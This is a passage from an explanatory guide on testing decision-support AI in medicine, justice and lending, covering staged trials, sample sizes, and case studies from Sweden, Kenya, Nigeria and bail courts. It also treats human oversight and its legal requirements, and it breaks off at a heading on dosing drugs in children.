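Researchers divide the stages differently. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, for example, lists six because it also counts developing the model and testing it on existing data from other places and times.

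### Silent running

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound scans of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys will need surgery. It had an AUC of 0.90 on scans held back from its training data. When the team ran it silently on 523 new kidneys at a Toronto children's hospital, it flagged every kidney and its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

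The model performed poorly on the new scans mainly because of their file format. The training scans were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and saving the new scans as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85. The team had first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had a different mix of left and right kidneys, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. A test on the original data could not have revealed the format problem, because all of those scans had the same format.

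After retraining the model, the team ran it silently on another 711 kidneys, because they had used the first set to decide what to fix. The AUC was 0.91. The model flagged 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery and 46% of those that didn't, or about 73 correct flags and 293 false ones. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens after a kidney is flagged.

A silent run needs reliable outcomes to compare with the scores. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported measures like the AUC, but far fewer described checking the model's output against what clinicians on site found to be true.

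### A supervised pilot in Nigeria

Running a system silently cannot show how people will respond to it. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied this at two clinics in Kano without putting patients at risk. A community health worker examined each patient, drafted a care plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Later, the physician rated both of the health worker's plans without knowing which one the model had influenced.

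The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also gave mixed results. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer tests that would have come back negative for malaria, but more that would have come back negative for anaemia and urinary infections.

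A clinic that judged this pilot by user satisfaction or the quality of users' notes would have moved on to the next stage. The health workers also did little to filter out bad advice. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but they picked the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's only slightly more often than chance.

The pilot also exposed a software error in the experiment that always showed physicians the unassisted plan before the assisted one. The team corrected the error and used physicians' ratings only from the 491 visits after the fix.

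### Choosing what to randomise

A randomised comparison can assign cases, decision-makers or whole sites to the new system.

| Unit | Advantage | Main problem | Suitable example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Needs the fewest cases | A doctor who learns from the system may treat the other cases differently | Software that sorts scans before anyone reads them |
| Decision-maker | Each person works in one way throughout | Colleagues can share what they learn | An assistant that a doctor uses all day |
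| Site | Staff who work together all use the same system | There may be too few sites | An alert that reorganises a whole ward |

Randomising which decision-makers get a system can also reveal that they rarely use it. In a large pilot cited by Liu and colleagues, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers access to a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

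In a stepped-wedge design, every site eventually gets the system, but chance decides the order.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | Off | On | On | On |
| Ward B | Off | Off | On | On |
| Ward C | Off | Off | Off | On |

Suppose deaths fall from 10% in January to 8% in April because winter infections are ending. Analysts who simply compared the months before and after the switch would credit the system with the fall. In a stepped-wedge trial, they can compare wards that have the system with wards that don't in the same month. They can't do this in April, because every ward has the system by then. Three wards would also be far too few to separate the system's effect from ordinary differences between wards.

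### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose a hospital group hopes that a system will reduce a bad outcome from 10% of cases to 8%. It wants 80% power, which means that if the fall is real, the trial has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

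n = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

The two arms together need about 6,400 cases. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 10% to 9%, takes about 27,000.

Randomising groups also raises the number, because cases in the same group resemble each other. The intra-group correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups. For groups of m cases, analysts multiply the sample by the design effect:

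1 + (m − 1)ρ

With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. Each arm then needs about 6,350 cases, or 127 groups.

Making the groups larger increases power much less than adding more groups. With 500 cases in each group, the design effect is 10.98, and each arm still needs about 71 groups. As groups grow, the required number approaches 3,200 × 0.02 = 64, so a trial with 30 hospitals in each arm could not reach 80% power no matter how many patients they treated.

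### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested opaque image-reading software for breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, the software assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and helped them find suspicious areas.

Finding more cancers at screening does not by itself prove a benefit, since some might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before a woman's next screening round or within two years of her last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomised 105,934 women, 19 of whom they excluded.

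| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval-cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning they would accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher. The upper limit corresponds to a rate 18% higher, so AI-supported screening met that test. ecancer reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial did not prove a reduction.

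Screening caught a significantly larger share of cancers with AI. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* also cites earlier results in which radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, although its headline misstates the finding on interval cancers. A screening programme that is short of radiologists can therefore justify using this AI without being able to follow its calculation.

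That justification covers only the use the trial tested. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara version 1.7.0. The results do not show that another product would do as well, or that Transpara could read scans without a radiologist.

### Student advising at 11 universities

The seven-point rise in graduation at Georgia State University comes from one site in a larger trial called MAAPS. Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, the independent evaluation, covers 10,037 students at 11 American universities who came from low-income families or were the first in their family to attend college. The trial randomly assigned some of them to receive a dedicated adviser, regular degree planning, and help when alerts, some generated by a data system, suggested that they were going off track.

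After six years, 70% of students in each group had graduated. Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the trial, judged that it was well conducted and had found no significant effect on either main outcome. At Georgia State, graduation rose from 61% to 68% among 964 students (p = 0.018).

If the programme had no effect at any of the 11 sites, the chance that at least one would show a difference this significant by luck, in either direction, would be 1 − 0.982¹¹, or about 18%. But Georgia State had developed the programme and was the only university to run it for six years, while the others stopped after three. Ithaka S+R blames the overall result on the shorter programmes, problems in delivering them and the pandemic. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it, because the university that continued was not chosen at random.

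The gain at Georgia State was also concentrated among Black students, whose graduation rate rose from 55% to 70%. Among other students, the rate was 68% without the programme and 69% with it. Black students had received more of the advising, even though the alerts did not use race.

A college cannot credit the 7 points to the predictor, because the students also got advisers with lighter caseloads, mostly 150 students or fewer. A trial with three groups could separate the two effects. One group would get ordinary advising, the second would get advisers with lighter caseloads, and the third would get those advisers plus the predictor's alerts. The difference between the second and third groups would be the effect of the alerts.

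### A language-model assistant in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model that checks clinicians' notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. An earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), estimated that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 of Penda's visits a year. Every surveyed clinician who had the tool believed it improved their care.

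Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the assistant in a randomised trial, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinicians at 16 clinics, rather than patients, because a clinician who used the assistant for one patient might remember its advice for the next. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis or death. The team planned for about 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1% with a design effect of 1.5.

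Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the team adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77. This suggests fewer failures with the assistant, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, so there may be no effect. The adjustment mattered because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The busiest clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients with the assistant and 401 without it. The likely effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

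Expert reviewers found better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the assisted group. As in Nigeria, better records did not bring a clear improvement for patients, although the Kenyan trial could have missed a modest one. The assistant might still be worth using, since it cost about $0.04 per patient while spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15.

### Expanding and stopping

After a good trial result, the organisation adds sites in steps. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends deciding explicitly whether to expand, revise or stop, based on evidence the organisation specified beforehand. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for a system can explain away each bad result.

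Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients normally suffer a serious delay in treatment. The hospital extends the use of a new alert to 200 more patients and will stop the expansion if too many of them suffer such a delay. At the normal rate, it expects four delays. The chance of stopping depends on where the hospital sets the limit.

| True rate of serious delay | Stop at 7 or more | Stop at 9 or more |
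|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 11% | 2% |
| 4% | 69% | 41% |
| 6% | 96% | 85% |

The stricter limit of seven detects a doubling of the risk much more often, but it also stops a harmless system in one of every nine expansions. If a false stop leads only to a week of review, seven is the better limit.

Stopping a trial early because a system seems to work requires more caution. If researchers test for a benefit at five evenly spaced points during it, using the 5% level each time, a useless system has about a 14% chance of passing at least once. They can lower this to 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each point. In Kenya, an independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial.

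### Monitoring after release

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) separates monitoring a model's performance from monitoring patients' outcomes. A model can stay accurate after doctors have stopped responding to its alerts, and then only the outcomes will show that the benefit has gone. But outcomes also change for other reasons, such as a new drug, so a worrying trend may call for another experiment.

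If its ethics committee agrees, a hospital can keep a comparison group by leaving the alert silent for a random 5% of patients. The hospital should also decide in advance who can switch the system off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

### Delay and ethics

Trials withhold a system from people it might help. If the system in the sample-size example reduces bad outcomes from 10% to 8%, the 3,200 people in the comparison group will have 64 bad outcomes that it would have prevented. Waiting for a trial can therefore leave people worse off, as Shirali and colleagues showed of waiting for better predictions.

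Skipping the trial is also risky. If the system instead raised the rate to 12%, a hospital group that used it on 100,000 patients a year would cause 2,000 extra bad outcomes in that time and might never find out. Hospitals took a similar risk with Epic's first sepsis model. A trial need not delay the rollout, because most organisations can't train all their staff at once and would introduce the system gradually anyway. They can randomise the order in which sites get it and learn from the results.

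When nobody knows whether a system helps, assigning it at random does not knowingly leave either group worse off. A lottery is also a fair way to share scarce places. Some critics object to letting chance decide who gets help, and their objection is stronger when people cannot refuse to take part, as in an experiment on risk scores for defendants awaiting trial.

### Models that change during a trial

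Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional trials are poorly suited to AI because a model may be out of date by the time the results arrive. The Kenyan assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already old when the results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues accept that their findings describe one moment rather than a fixed level of ability. But enrolment took less than three months and follow-up two weeks, so most of the delay came after data collection. An organisation that runs its own trial can act on the results long before a journal publishes them.

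Adaptive designs let researchers change a trial according to rules they set at the start. For example, a hospital could compare the current version of an alert with usual care, add an updated version as a third group, and drop whichever version does worse. Analysts should compare each version's patients only with patients who joined the trial while that version was in use, since outcomes can change over time.

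Another remedy is a change plan, in which the maker and the regulator agree in advance which updates the maker may release and what evidence each one needs. The FDA has formalised such plans for medical devices that use machine learning, under the name "predetermined change control plan". A hospital could write a similar plan for its sepsis alert:

| Change | Evidence needed before release |
|---|---|
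| New alert threshold | A check on the past three months of cases |
| Same inputs, refitted to newer data | Four weeks of silent running, with no subgroup's AUC falling by more than 0.02 |
| New type of model | Silent running and a supervised pilot; a new trial if staff make noticeably different decisions |
| Alert orders antibiotics by itself | A new randomised trial |

Under the plan, small changes can proceed quickly, but a change to what the system is allowed to do must go through every stage again.

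### What trials cannot show

Few trials are large enough to measure rare harms. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients with the assistant and 17 without it died or went to hospital. Detecting a modest difference in such events would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial. Even if none of 5,000 patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could be as high as 3 in 5,000.

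Measuring a more frequent outcome in place of a rare one is not always safe. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* discusses software that labels anatomy during gallbladder surgery, partly to help surgeons avoid cutting the bile duct. Major injuries to the duct are rare, so a trial might measure the accuracy of the labels instead. Accurate labels do not prove that surgeons cause fewer injuries, and finding out whether injuries fall will probably require monitoring many hospitals for years. In the meantime, a hospital has to rely on an analysis of how the software could fail.

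Short trials also miss slow changes, such as clinicians losing skills they no longer practise. Other effects appear only when everyone uses a system. If software helps half of a town's jobseekers write better applications, they may get jobs that the other half would have got. A trial would then show a large benefit even though the number of people in work had not changed. Researchers would have to randomise whole towns to detect this displacement.

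## Keeping the decision with a person

The Swedish and Kenyan trials tested software together with the people who used it. An organisation must also settle how much of the decision those people keep. The four common arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | Example | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Decides without a model | A jury reaches a verdict | There is no decision |
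| Decides with a model's advice | A judge sees a risk score before setting bail | There is no decision |
| Can veto the system | An official can cancel a benefit cut that software has scheduled | The cut goes ahead |
| Hears appeals | A bank employee reviews an automated refusal if the applicant complains | The refusal stands |

With a veto or an appeal, the software makes the decision first, so its mistakes stand if the reviewer is too busy to catch them. Appeals also help only the people who make them. If a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants and 50 of them appeal, even perfect reviewers will leave 950 errors uncorrected.

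### Two reasons for keeping a person

One reason to involve a person is that they may decide better than the software, which researchers can test. A doctor might do so because a patient tells them something missing from the record.

The other reason is that some decisions are legitimate only if an accountable person makes them, however accurate the software is. A judge who jails somebody has to hear them, give reasons and face review by a higher court. In the talk *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Imai (2025) noted that people may keep even suboptimal human decisions because they want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable". Evidence about accuracy can show how much accuracy people give up for this accountability, but not whether the trade is justified.

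A defendant may want somebody to consider facts that a scoring formula leaves out. One objection to keeping the decision with a person is that a legislature could adopt the formula and answer to voters for it, but the legislature would be answering for the formula in general. Having a person consider the omitted facts matters a great deal in deciding whether to jail somebody, but hardly at all in deciding whether to apply a train's emergency brake.

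### A bail score tested in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to be released (cash bail) or can go free on a signed promise to return to court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from a trial there that randomised whether the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor points score described earlier.

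The judge can err by requiring cash bail from someone who would have committed no new crime, or by releasing someone who is then arrested again. The first error cannot be observed, because nobody learns what a person given cash bail would have done without it. But the trial can still measure the change in the total error rate. Let B be the share of people given cash bail, M the share released and rearrested, and R the unknown share who would be rearrested if the judge released everyone on a signature.

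- **Correct cash bail:** R − M
- **Needless cash bail:** B − (R − M)
- **All errors:** M + B − (R − M) = 2M + B − R

Because chance created the two groups, R is the same in both on average, and it cancels out when analysts subtract one error rate from the other:

change in errors = 2 × (change in M) + (change in B)

For example, suppose showing the score raises B from 25% to 27% and lowers M from 18% to 17%. The change in errors is 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0, because for every 100 people, one extra needless bail decision offsets the one rearrest avoided.

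In the real trial, showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change the total error rate or the rate of either kind of error. Following the recommendation every time would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. The judge's decisions were preferable if a needless bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed rearrest. Below that ratio, the result was unclear. These data are interim, so the final results could differ.

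The comparison with the score alone depends partly on where the score's designers set the cut-off. In cases where the judge did not see the score, it recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the judge required it 25% of the time, according to counts in the preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024). A less strict cut-off might have reduced the needless bail decisions without changing how the score ranks people.

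The Public Safety Assessment is readable, so transparency does not guarantee that a model's advice will improve decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly conclude that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Judges who override the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

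To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They had no outcomes for people whom a judge had detained, but cases reached judges more or less at random, so they could estimate those outcomes from the results of more lenient judges.

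Overriding the algorithm raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report the same 90% and 10% in the journal version.

The better judges had similar experience to the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, none of which the algorithm used. The weaker judges gave more weight to race and other demographic facts. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

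The two bail studies suggest different conclusions, but they make different comparisons. The Wisconsin study compares the judge with the recommendations as issued, including their strict cut-off, while Angelova and colleagues remove the effect of the cut-off. The cities, judges and algorithms also differ. A court would therefore need to test its own judges before deciding whether to encourage overrides.

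The second study also allows a rough estimate of how much extra misconduct results from leaving the decision to judges. The defendant went free before trial in 83% of the cases, or about 31,400, and 2.4% of that number is about 750 extra cases with misconduct in under three and a half years. Someone who believes that only a judge may order detention could accept those extra cases, or try to reduce their number by training judges to use the facts that the best judges use.

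### Are people and AI better together?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights how much this depended on which was stronger. The combination beat the person by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

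Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, which would move an average performer to about the 70th percentile. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

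Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the researchers warn that this pattern may have other causes. The experiments varied widely, and AI agents collected the data with only small human checks. A hospital should therefore treat the averages as a reason to test both the AI alone and the doctor with AI, not as a forecast of its own results.

A trial of diagnosis from written cases shows why it matters to test the model alone as well. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Without the score for GPT-4 alone, the trial would have suggested that the model had little to offer, when in fact the physicians failed to benefit from a model that was better at the task than they were.

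### Automation bias and loss of skill

People can also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, of accepting a system's output without checking it enough. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another trial, bad advice from a model misled even physicians trained in AI, so warning reviewers about automation bias is unlikely to be enough.

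Routine use may also weaken the skills people need to notice a mistake. In 2025, Budzyń and co-authors published a study of 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Their clinics used AI in some procedures to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that in 1,443 procedures without AI, doctors found an adenoma 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced the software and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

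The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, and the heavier workload could explain the fall.

A Norwegian trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and found no clear loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

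| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the earlier study. Loss of skill is therefore possible but unproven. A clinic can watch for it by scheduling some procedures without AI and tracking what each doctor finds. These procedures also give the doctors practice.

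### Five conditions for real authority

A reviewer has real authority only with independent information, enough time, competence, the power to refuse and no penalty for refusing.

**Independent information** can give the reviewer facts that the system lacks. A loan officer who sees only a score of 41 has no basis for questioning it, but one who can call the applicant might learn that a missed payment was the bank's error. It may also help if reviewers write down their own judgment before seeing the system's output, so that the output doesn't anchor them. Sánchez suggests a similar habit for doctors but describes it as a hypothesis.

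**Competence** means skill at the task as well as familiarity with the software. Nine in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse when they overrode the algorithm, so an organisation should measure each reviewer's results instead of assuming that a senior person decides well.

The person making the decision must be able, in practice, to reject the system's recommendation. If rejecting it takes a supervisor's signature and accepting it takes one click, the supervisor holds much of the authority.

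**A penalty for refusing** can be informal. If a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice and that person commits a violent crime, the newspapers will blame the judge. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared bail cases with and without recommendations. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, possibly because it protected judges from blame if something went wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

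Even paperwork can discourage judges from departing from a risk score. Kentucky's House Bill 463 requires judges to consider a risk assessment, and Raji and colleagues cite it as an example of a rule that makes judges record a reason for departing from a score. They treat such rules as part of what an evaluation should test. Written reasons help a defendant who appeals, but if judges must give them only when they disagree with the score, they can save work by agreeing. A court could remove that incentive by requiring a short reason whether or not the judge follows the score.

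### How much time a reviewer has

**Time** is the easiest condition to check. Suppose an insurer gives one doctor 300 proposed refusals to review in an eight-hour day:

8 × 60 × 60 / 300 = 96 seconds per case

A doctor who reviews an insurer's cases has to open each file, read the patient's history, compare it with the policy and record a decision. If a careful review takes six minutes, a doctor working eight hours without breaks can do 80 a day, so the insurer needs four doctors for 300 cases a day.

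The insurer might object that most cases are easy. If 270 of them take 30 seconds each, the doctor has 11.5 minutes for each of the other 30. This works only if somebody can reliably tell which cases are easy. If the same software sorts them, its high-confidence mistakes will get only 30 seconds of review. The insurer should therefore give a random sample of the "easy" cases a full review and count the errors.

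### How to detect rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving a system's output without really judging it. The override rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer goes against the system. A low rate is a warning sign, but it could also mean the system is usually right. An organisation can tell the difference by hiding the recommendation in a random share of cases and later comparing the reviewer's decisions in those cases with the hidden recommendations. The Wisconsin trial provides the figures for such a comparison.

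| | Cases | Judge and score disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the score | 943 | 284 (30.1%) |
| Judge saw the score | 948 | 232 (24.5%) |

Seeing the score made the judge slightly more likely to agree with it, but the judge still went against it in about a quarter of cases and so was not rubber-stamping it. If disagreement had fallen from 30% to 1%, the court would have had reason to worry.

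The mid-Atlantic judges showed that a high override rate isn't proof of good judgement either. An organisation can measure whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting test cases. It takes old cases with known answers, attaches a wrong recommendation to some of them and mixes them in with the day's work. Airports do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

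Suppose a reviewer catches 10 of 40 planted errors. The catch rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 40%. If the system makes six real errors a day among 300 cases and the reviewer catches a quarter of them, four or five get through. The test also needs old cases with correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

Staff should know that the organisation uses planted cases, but not which cases are planted, and no planted decision should reach a real patient or customer. Frequent planted errors could make reviewers more alert than usual, so the organisation should plant them sparingly and collect results over several months. If the catch rate is low, it should check whether reviewers have enough time and information before blaming them.

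### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing each case.

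These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which include credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. For high-risk AI built into products, they will start on 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

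Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

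A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee rubber-stamp decisions based on a score. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA had given a score to a lender, which then refused a loan, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if a person at the bank gives the final approval.

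California goes further for health insurance. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A doctor who signs refusals without opening the files does not meet that standard, but a regulator might need the insurer's time records to prove it.

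California requires a person to decide, Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, and Article 22 often gives people only a right to human review after the decision. An organisation that complies with one of these laws may still break another.

### Financial regulators' doubts

Some regulators doubt that a person can check every output. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, thought it more important to keep overall accountability. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, June 2026), the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden discussed AI agents that trade and make payments by themselves, and said that relying on a human in the loop for all their actions was "unlikely to be realistic".

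The time needed for human checks supports Breeden's view. If agents make 10,000 payments an hour and each check takes 96 seconds, a bank needs 267 people checking continuously. Breeden suggests considering market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI caused a meltdown. People would then set the limits in advance instead of approving each trade.

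That is reasonable for small payments that a bank can reverse. It is harder to justify for jailing someone or refusing an operation, where the person affected may be entitled to have somebody consider their case. If a court or an insurer has too few people to review every case, it can hire more reviewers or, where the law permits, let software approve releases and treatments but leave every refusal to a person. An executive accountable for a whole system also needs the same conditions as a reviewer, including the power to switch the system off without penalty.

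## Choosing among the options: four worked cases

An organisation can choose a design by listing what it must know and keeping only the options that can provide that information. It should run the quickest tests first, because many unsuitable options fail a test that takes an afternoon.

| What the decision needs | Option | What the option leaves unknown | Cheapest test that could rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
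| A forecast | Opaque predictor | How it behaves on new kinds of case | Silent run on recent local cases |
| A forecast with reasons people can contest | Interpretable model | Whether its inputs cause the outcome | Comparison of its error costs with an opaque model's |
| Fixed criteria, or steps in a fixed order | Rule-governed system | How it handles cases nobody foresaw | Ten awkward past cases, worked through on paper |
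| The effect of an action | Causal model fitted to records | Hidden confounders | A negative control |
| The effect of an action | Staged experiment | Rare or slow harms | A sample-size calculation |
| Answers for cases outside the data | Mechanistic model | Whether its assumptions hold there | Measurements from a few of the new cases |
| A limit on dangerous failures | Hybrid with independent protection | Failures nobody listed | A list of everything the two parts share |
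| An accountable decision | Human-held authority | How well the person decides | The minutes available per case |

Most high-stakes decisions have several of these needs, so the organisation has to combine options and check that no part undermines the evidence another provides. For example, if a lender publishes readable rules but also lets a secret score reject applicants who pass them, the rules do not explain those rejections. If no combination passes this check, the organisation can limit the system to a smaller task, such as approving easy cases, and leave the rest to people.

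### Refusing a loan

A lender needs to predict which applicants will repay, and those it refuses need specific reasons they can check. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has said that the duty to give reasons applies equally to black-box models, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* adds that a lender is not excused from the duty by calling its model proprietary or uninterpretable.

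Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that the CFPB made to its credit rules in July 2026. None concerns reasons for refusal, but one removes the "effects test", which covered neutral policies that hurt one group more than another. A lender that wants to avoid such effects should write that into its own requirement.

An opaque model with SHAP is a poor choice here because the explanation may give an applicant the wrong reason. A written income limit is easy to contest, but it contains a forecast that nobody has tested. Loan officers working without a model may treat identical applicants differently.

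The lender could instead use an integer scorecard and let an officer correct the records behind it. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and the card gives 12 points if debt payments take less than 40% of income and 4 if they take more. An applicant with 44 points learns that her payments take 43% of her income and that she would have passed, with 52 points, if they took less than 40%. If she has already repaid one of the debts, she can prove it and the officer can recalculate her score.

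Choosing the scorecard may reduce accuracy only slightly, because lending conditions change. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, fitted models to loans that the online lender LendingClub made in 2011–2012 and tested them on loans from 2015–2016. The AUC of a large neural network fell from 0.720 to 0.681, while that of a logistic regression with eight inputs rose by 0.020, to at least 0.694. One of those inputs was the interest rate, which already reflected LendingClub's view of the borrower's risk, so a lender still deciding whether to lend might not do as well.

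The lender should switch to an opaque model if the model would save more money on later loans than it costs to run and explain, and if its stated reasons are correct. The lender can check the reasons by taking 300 randomly chosen refusals and rerunning the model on each with the stated fact changed. If this turns up no wrong reasons, the share of refusals with a wrong reason is probably below 1%.

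### Dosing a drug in children

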